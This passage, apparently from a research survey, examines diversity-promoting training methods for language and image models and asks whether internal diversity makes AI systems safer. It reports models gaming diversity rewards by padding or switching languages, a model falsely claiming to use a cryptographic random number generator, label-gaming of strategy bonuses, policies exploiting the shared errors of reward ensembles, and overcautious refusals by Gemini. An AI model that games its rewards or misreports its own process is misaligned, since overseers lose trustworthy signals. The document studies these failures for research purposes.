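Some published examples suggest that part of the variety is superficial. One prompt asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without any explanation. The original 70-billion-parameter model named Amazon four times. After DARLING, the model named three different shops in four answers, each with a long explanation. It named Bellroy twice, and the researchers count those two answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, even though the prompt asked for no reasons. Another prompt asked for a number between 1 and 100. The original model picked 53 each time, and the trained one picked 53, 73, 67 and 53. In three of its four answers, the trained model also wrote that it had used a cryptographically strong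 random number generator, which is almost certainly false for a model that is only writing text.

For maths, the researchers used labels from another language model to train a second classifier, which judges whether two solutions use different strategies. The maths results are stronger evidence because correctness doesn't depend on the classifier. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over four competitions.

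| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Quality × rare word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

DARLING's advantage grows from 3.5 to 7.6 points as the number of attempts increases, as expected if its solutions are more varied. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the gain at 128 attempts was 10.2 points. On OlympiadBench, where ordinary training had lost some solutions, DARLING solved 76.4% of problems within 128 attempts, compared with 73.8% for the original model.

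The second row shows another case of reward hacking. When the diversity score counted word sequences that appeared in no other answer, the model often switched to another language or added reflections on how hard the problem was. In one example, it gave its final answer and then wrote about which parts had been tough, what it had learned and how it would rate itself. The added question about powers of 5 in the coin problem was the same kind of padding, though it involved a different model and a different measure. DARLING also checks only the final answer in maths, but its classifier doesn't reward padding unless it labels the padding as a new strategy.

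### Numbered roles and a quality threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a different method, MoDA, to keep quality high. The model answers each prompt six times, each time after a short instruction that it is role 1, role 2 and so on, with no description of the role. Training rewards each answer for its distance from the nearest of the other five, so the model gradually learns to give different kinds of answer in different roles.

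| | DARLING | MoDA |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as different | A classifier's judgement of meaning | Embedding distance to the nearest other answer |
| How quality enters | Multiplied by diversity | Diversity counts only above a threshold |
| Other protection | None | Penalties for length, wrong language and faulty format |
| How people get varied answers | Ask several times | Ask once under each role |

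The roles remove a limit on DQO and DARLING. Without roles, a model that chooses evenly among six books will name all six in only 1.5% of groups of six answers, while a model with six roles can always name all six. People can also leave the role out when they want one ordinary answer.

For the threshold, the researchers score five answers from the original model to each prompt and compute

threshold = lowest score + a fraction of (highest score − average score)

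If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 3. An answer can earn the diversity reward even if it scores below the original model's average of 4. The separate reward for quality is still higher for better answers.

The researchers also trained a version without the threshold, which added quality and diversity together with a weight of 100 on diversity. When this version used the roles, its accuracy on general tests was 5.4%, and the vectors representing its answers were almost at right angles to one another on average, much like random vectors. With the threshold and the same weight, accuracy was 71.6%. A plain sum with a weight of 1 reached 68.0% but added less variety.

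The main results for Qwen3-8B are mixed. The model can answer directly or write out hidden reasoning first, and the researchers trained and tested it both ways. Accuracy is the average over seven general tests, without roles. Distance is the average distance between answers to open-ended prompts. The last column is a quality score for varied answers to NoveltyBench's prompts.

| Version | Distance | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Quality of varied answers |
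|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, direct | 0.13 | 62.9% | 81.8% | 4.58 |
| MoDA, direct | 0.48 | 73.2% | 88.3% | 5.47 |
| Original, with reasoning | 0.14 | 75.8% | 86.8% | 4.90 |
| MoDA, with reasoning | 0.91 | 76.8% | 87.3% | 3.39 |

Without hidden reasoning, MoDA improved every figure in the table, including average accuracy on the general tests, which its training did not reward directly. But accuracy fell slightly on two of the seven tests. More than four fifths of the gain in pass@1 came from two others, and the original model was correct only 22% of the time on one of those. Training on the quality reward alone left average accuracy at 63.2%, so the roles or the diversity term seem to have contributed, but it is unclear how. Unlike DARLING's advantage, MoDA's shrinks with more attempts, from 10.3 points at pass@1 to 6.5 at pass@5. This is partly because more attempts leave less room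 for improvement, and these tests did not use the roles that make the answers vary.

With hidden reasoning, the distance rose to 0.91, close to that of the version without a threshold, and the quality of the varied answers fell by almost a third. General accuracy hardly changed, but the accuracy test leaves out the roles, so it can't measure this loss.

The penalties did not stop every trick. Another model, GLM-4-9B, mixed languages so badly during training that the researchers raised the penalty for this at least a hundredfold. It also learned to start answers with needless phrases such as "As a model...", because the reward model gives long answers higher scores. Removing these phrases raised the score for its varied answers from 2.7 to 3.3, still below the original model's 4.1.

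After training, Qwen3-8B's six roles named six different books instead of all naming *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Four of the titles contain the word "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These are different books with different plots, and an embedding of the whole answer would count them as different. But the repeated word suggests that the model found its new answers partly by varying a phrase, and some of the four fit a request about top book lists less well.

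### Checking that a strategy is what it claims to be

A designer can also ask the model to name its strategy, then reward rare names. This reward is easy to exploit because the model can rename a strategy without changing it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, deal with this in a system that writes programs for planning problems, such as finding the shortest delivery route. For each problem, the model declares one of three strategies: call a standard solver, write an exact algorithm, or search for a good approximate solution. It then writes the program, and the training system runs it. Only programs that give a correct enough result can earn a diversity bonus. The part of the bonus that rewards an uncommon strategy comes from this formula:

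bonus = −ln(share of successful programs with the same strategy) / ln(number of successful programs)

Suppose eight programs succeed: six call a solver and two search approximately. Each of the six gets a diversity bonus of 0.14, and each of the two gets 0.67. A model could collect the larger bonus by writing a program that calls a solver and labelling it an approximate search. Rule-based checks compare the label with the code. If they don't match, the program gets no diversity bonus and doesn't count towards either method's share.

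The method also groups programs by running time to reward variety within a strategy. This is a cruder proxy, because two programs can use the same algorithm and differ only in how much unnecessary work they do. Zhang and colleagues report that the bonus did not make programs slow, and that their model led in pass@1 and had larger gains in pass@8, though they changed the training data as well as the reward.

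The check works because a program's code contains evidence of its method. A rule can detect a call to a solver, but writing a rule to detect whether two essays make different arguments would be much harder.

### Image generators

Image generators narrow in a similar way. In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) found that two earlier methods produced increasingly cartoonish and over-saturated pictures of a dog washing dishes as training raised the reward. The narrowing came with a loss of quality that the reward did not measure.

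*GARDO* addresses both problems in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates 24 images for each prompt during training. The method calculates each image's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average. It then multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in an embedding space and leaves negative advantages unchanged.

Multiplying the rewards themselves can make a good but ordinary output less likely, and this order of steps avoids that problem. GARDO still makes a good ordinary image more likely, though by less than a good unusual one, and it doesn't reward a bad image for being unusual.

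GARDO also applies the KL penalty to only about a tenth of the images, the ones whose reward is suspiciously high compared with the scores from two other models. The table shows results after training that rewarded images for containing the right objects, in the right number and position. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

| Version | Trained score | Diversity | HPSv3 |
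|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 21.8 | 9.70 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 15.6 | 6.73 |
| With a KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 21.7 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity part | 0.95 | 20.0 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 25.0 | 9.27 |

Ordinary training lowered diversity by more than a quarter. GARDO reached the same level on the score used for training, and its model ended up more diverse than the original. Adding its diversity component also improved HPSv3, so the extra variety did not come from worse images. HPSv3 was still slightly below its original value. The ordinary KL penalty gave a better HPSv3 but a much lower result on the score used for training.

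GARDO also helped on a task slightly outside the model's training. A model trained with GARDO to draw one to nine objects drew exactly ten in 38% of cases, compared with 28% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 1% for the original model.

### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google withdrew the Gemini app's feature for generating images of people because it produced varied images for requests that did not allow variety. The feature had been available for about three weeks, and some of its images were inaccurate or offensive. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

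According to Raghavan, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see people of different ethnicities. But the tuning did not account for requests that clearly ruled out a range, such as those for a specific type of person or for people in a particular historical setting. Separately, he said the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

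The system took a rule that suited one kind of request and applied it to another kind. Measuring how varied the people in the images are would not reveal the mistake, because the inaccurate images could score very well. A general measure of image quality might not reveal it either, because a historically inaccurate image can still be sharp and attractive. Setting a threshold for each prompt would help only if the model that scores the images checks them against the prompt's implied requirements as well as its explicit ones.

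Raghavan did not say whether the tuning had changed the model's weights or the wording of users' requests. The case is therefore evidence about applying one diversity goal everywhere, not about any particular training term.

Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and promised extensive testing before restoring the feature. In August 2024 it began restoring it with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who used it in English. The new version did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or images of children.

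## Whether internal diversity makes a system safer

Varied answers are useful to someone who wants a choice. The safety argument for internal diversity is about what a system does in situations that its training left open. It has four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Training data often fit several rules or goals that lead to different behaviour in new situations.
2. A diversity objective can make the members of a system learn different ones.
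3. Their disagreement then warns that a situation is ambiguous, or lets the system choose cautiously.
4. The measure of diversity tracks the differences that matter.

### One reward, two goals

In one video game experiment, an agent received a reward only for collecting a coin. It learned to go to the end of the level instead, because during training that usually led it to the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the case to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the designer has specified the right one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the problem goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not outside it. The agent stays good at reaching the goal it learned, so the failure is not a lack of ability.

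Classifiers that learn shortcuts have the same problem. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show a thin drain that doctors use to treat the condition. A classifier that relies on the drain does worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

One objection is that the data often favour one rule. In the coloured-digits task, colour predicted the training labels better than the digit did, so the model learned the wrong rule. Another objection is that better training may teach the right goal without any diversity. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows in theory and in experiments that training for the highest average reward on a fixed set of situations can produce the wrong goal. It proposes minimising the agent's largest regret instead, where regret is the gap between the reward the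 agent gets and the best possible reward.

Suppose the coin is at the end in 999 of 1,000 training levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses only 0.1% of the average reward, but it misses the whole reward in the remaining level. Training to minimize the largest regret therefore concentrates on that level, where reaching the coin and reaching the end are different goals. This works only if training can include such a level, so the case for diversity is strongest when designers don't have one and can't foresee what it would look like.

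### Two rules from one dataset

Lee, Yao and Finn's method, DivDis, tries to learn both rules. It gives one network several heads, which are small final layers that each make their own prediction from shared features. Suppose every labelled picture shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so that a network could go by the animal or by the background. DivDis also needs unlabelled pictures from the new situation, and it minimises

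loss = heads' errors on labelled data + λ₁ × mutual information between heads on unlabelled data + λ₂ × imbalance

The first term makes every head fit the labelled data. The second makes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data independent of one another. The third penalises a head whose overall mix of predictions is far from the expected mix, to keep it from labelling every new picture a camel.

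Rewarding disagreement directly would not work as well. Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and the first head goes by the animal:

| Second head | Disagreement with the first | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by the animal | 0% | 0.69 |
| Always predicts the opposite of the first head | 100% | 0.69 |
| Goes by the background | 50% | 0 |

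The second head in the middle row disagrees the most but still depends only on the animal. Mutual information penalises it as heavily as an exact copy, because either head's prediction determines the other's.

After training, the system finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them. The system then keeps the head that gets the most right. In the example, one labelled picture of a cow on sand is enough.

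The main test used photographs of birds. Every labelled photograph showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, while the unlabelled ones also included waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The table gives the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations had the lowest, with two members or heads in each case.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | 34.8% |
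| Independent ensemble, best member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The middle row shows that the extra labels were not responsible for the gain. Both independently trained networks had learned the background, so neither was a good choice. With four labels from the new situation, DivDis beat two methods that trained further on 128.

DivDis also worked on a more practical problem, recognising tumours in tissue from a hospital that was not in the labelled data. It reached 90.4%, and the best competing method reached 86.7%. It did less well on photographs of faces. When researchers could tune each method using group labels, DivDis reached 55.0% on the worst group and one competing method reached 81.1%.

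### Dependence on the unlabelled data

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much DivDis and the related method D-BAT depend on their set-up. The tests assumed that someone always picks the best head, so a poor result means no head had learned the right rule.

The mix of unlabelled data mattered a great deal, as the cow example shows. Half of the unlabelled pictures resemble the labelled ones, so the heads have to agree on them. To be independent, two heads must disagree on half of all the pictures, which means every cow on sand and every camel on grass. A second head that uses the background rule does this. But if the unlabelled set contained only cows on sand and camels on grass, the two rules would disagree on every picture, their mutual information would again be at its maximum, and DivDis would push the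 second head away from the background rule.

D-BAT trains the members to disagree on every unlabelled input, so it works best when the set contains only inputs on which they should disagree, and worse with an even mix. In tests with pairs of small images, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix differed from the one that suited the method best. Adding heads or changing the weight on diversity did not make up for the loss. To choose the right mix, a designer would have to foresee the new situation.

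Benoit and colleagues also prove that diverse heads can all be bad. Suppose three heads label two new pictures of cows as "cow, camel", "camel, cow" and "camel, camel". Every pair of heads disagrees on at least one picture, but no head gets more than one right. The proof extends this to 2N − 1 heads for N new inputs.

In practice, the methods work because networks learn some rules more readily than others, so the results depend on the network. Replacing the best network design with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. In one experiment, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the labelled data stayed fixed and only the unlabelled pictures changed. With the first set of pictures, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple network and 56.7% with a ResNet-18. With the second set, the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 reached 77.0%.

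These results show that a diversity objective's success depends on information about the new situation, which the designer has to supply through the unlabelled data and the choice of network. Such an objective can still make members learn different rules, as DivDis did with the birds.

### Later methods

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, drop the diversity objective. Their method, HyRe, attaches 100 heads to a reward model and adds the output of a fixed random network to each, which helps to keep the heads different. It then uses a few labelled examples from a new user or task to weight the heads:

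weight of a head ∝ exp(−number of mistakes)

A head with no mistakes gets about 20 times the weight of a head with three. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the original model with 2 billion parameters scored 88.4% and a plain average of the heads scored 87.1%. HyRe scored 88.5% with five labelled examples per task and 89.7% with ten. The best possible weights would have scored 93.1%, so the heads differed in useful ways, but the plain average did not benefit from this.

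HyRe did no better than the plain average on four datasets where the inputs themselves had changed, such as photographs from different places. Lee and colleagues suspect that no combination of the heads produced the right behaviour there. They also cannot guarantee that the heads will stay different, and if they all became the same, the weights would have no effect.

For language models, the evidence from explicit diversity objectives is weaker. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* tested negative correlation learning, extra weight on wrong predictions, and extra weight on confident ones. None of the three made an ensemble significantly better on unfamiliar text than an ensemble of independently trained models.

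### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between models can help predict their performance even when they weren't trained to be diverse. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tests ways of predicting, without labels, how well image classifiers will do on unfamiliar data. One method measures how often separately trained models agree. Its predictions had a rank correlation with actual performance of 0.926 on one dataset and 0.979 on another, although the models' confidence no longer matched their accuracy on either.

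That is good evidence that disagreement can show which models will perform poorly on a dataset. Deciding whether to act on a single input requires a more precise warning, and disagreement is harder to rely on when training searches for inputs that score well. Reward models are used in this kind of training, and designers hope that an ensemble of them will disagree about the answers that a single one overrates.

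In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then trained each five times to score answers. On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, they gave the top score to different outputs more than half the time.

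An ensemble can combine its scores in several ways, some more cautious than others. This invented example has three reward models and three answers:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploits one model's error | 9, 1, 1 | 3.7 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Exploits an error all three share | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

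The cautious rules reject the answer that only one model overrates, but no rule can reject the one that all three overrate, because the scores contain no sign of a problem.

Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest reward models they were testing to pick summaries, and a still larger reward model to compare the picks with ordinary summaries. The picks won 85.3% of comparisons when a single reward model chose them, 87.3% when five models that shared their pretraining did, and 90% when the five came from separate pretraining runs. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and a plain mean was usually among the best. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging the scores rather than from combining them cautiously.

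The ensembles still failed where their reward models shared an error. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded general quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains little that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to be uncertain about borderline cases but too confident far from their training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

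Later work has not removed the problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys methods that let reward ensembles use fewer computing resources by sharing most of the network. It reports that adapters inside the network resisted reward hacking better than separate final layers did. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained on school maths with rewards from several evaluator models instead of known answers. Its accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator.

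Disagreement is therefore useful as a warning, but agreement is weak evidence of safety, especially after training against the members that agree.

### How often models share an error

We can judge whether a diversity measure tracks the right differences by the errors it predicts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that a measure of how differently models generate their answers can predict when they fail in the same way. To measure shared failure, the paper pairs two models' attempts at the same question, keeps the pairs in which at least one attempt is wrong, and counts how often both give the same wrong answer.

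But nobody had trained those models to score well on the measure, so the result doesn't show whether the measure would be a good training target.

There is also less independence to measure than the number of models suggests. Developers often use a panel of language models to judge other models' answers. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their verdicts are worth about as much as

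effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A safety check that required unanimous agreement would have passed those 51 errors.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat better ratio, with ten judges worth 3.5 independent votes. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. When the researchers treated every vote as independent, 79% of small test panels showed a statistically significant result, compared with 52% when they counted each pair of answers only once.

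### Diverse goals and beliefs

A broader version of the safety argument comes from biology and psychology. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that Goodhart's law, addiction and teaching to the test share one mechanism, which they call proxy failure.

In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a 2024 commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues reply that having many proxies protects a mind. Hunger, thirst and the desire to mate each stand in for evolutionary success, and each would be harmful if it alone controlled behavior. Separate brain circuits serve these drives, and another region arbitrates between the drives like a parliament. In addiction, a single goal takes over. They make the same argument about beliefs, since each belief is a partial description of the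 world and a person with several is less likely to get stuck.

They add that diversity needs periods of separation. In the studies they cite, groups did worse when members communicated too much, and better when members first worked alone and then combined their solutions. They conclude that AI systems with different objectives and ways of working should coexist.

The commentary argues by analogy and reports no experiment of its own. Its mechanism is plausible when the proxies fail in different ways, as when only one reward model overrates an answer. If all the proxies make the same mistake, a parliament would vote for it. Diverse goals also bring a risk that diverse predictions do not, because some of the goals may be bad. The effect of a bad goal depends largely on the arbiter's rule. If every member can veto an action, a flawed member can block good ones, while averaging lets one extreme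 member outweigh the rest.

In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) responded to the commentaries on the original article and credited quite a few of them with "viable solutions or at least mitigation strategies".

### The regress objection

If a system relies on diversity to protect it against bad proxies, its designer has to make sure it really is diverse. Training for diversity requires a numerical measure of it, and that measure is another proxy. The system's members can raise it without learning anything different, as in learner collusion. A second measure could be used to check the first, but training on both would put the second under the same pressure, and adding a third would have the same problem.

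The reply is that diversity does not have to be a training target. It can come from different data, different designs or different makers, each of whom is only trying to build a good system. Samuelsson, in another commentary on *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, similarly argues that children learn a lot from play because it has no learning target to game. Once schools use play to reach narrow, measurable goals, it can become a proxy failure too.

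Eisenstein and colleagues' results support the reply. Their most useful ensembles got their diversity from separate pretraining runs, with no term in the objective rewarding disagreement. However, this takes a lot of compute because each member needs its own pretraining.

Models from separate makers are less diverse than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 13% by chance, and 60% on the second, against 33% by chance. Having the same maker raised these rates by only 6.6 and 2.2 percentage points, so most of the agreement remained when the makers differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, although the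 researchers knew of no connection between them.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a larger difference between error correlations within and across model families. In a panel of 21 judges that label products for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula for effective votes, 21 judges from one family would be worth 1.8 votes, and 21 from different families would be worth 2.7. Adding more families soon brings little further benefit, because even an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.34 would never be worth more than 2.9 votes.

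The questions themselves may be part of the reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes many shared errors to attractive wrong options. If a question misleads almost anyone who has read the usual texts, a model that another developer trains on similar texts will make the same mistake. In that case, training on different data would do more to prevent shared errors than switching developers.

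Someone also has to choose the sources, and may use a diversity measure to do so. The measure is then a proxy again, but choosing sources optimizes it much less than training would. A company that picks the five least similar of 20 existing models chooses among 15,504 combinations, whereas training can adjust billions of weights until the score rises.

DivDis suggests another way to stop the regress, by testing the members against facts that the diversity measure did not supply. If its heads differ only in useless ways, a few correct labels will show that none of them does well. But those labels have to come from the new situation, so they arrive too late if the designer needed to prevent the first mistake there.
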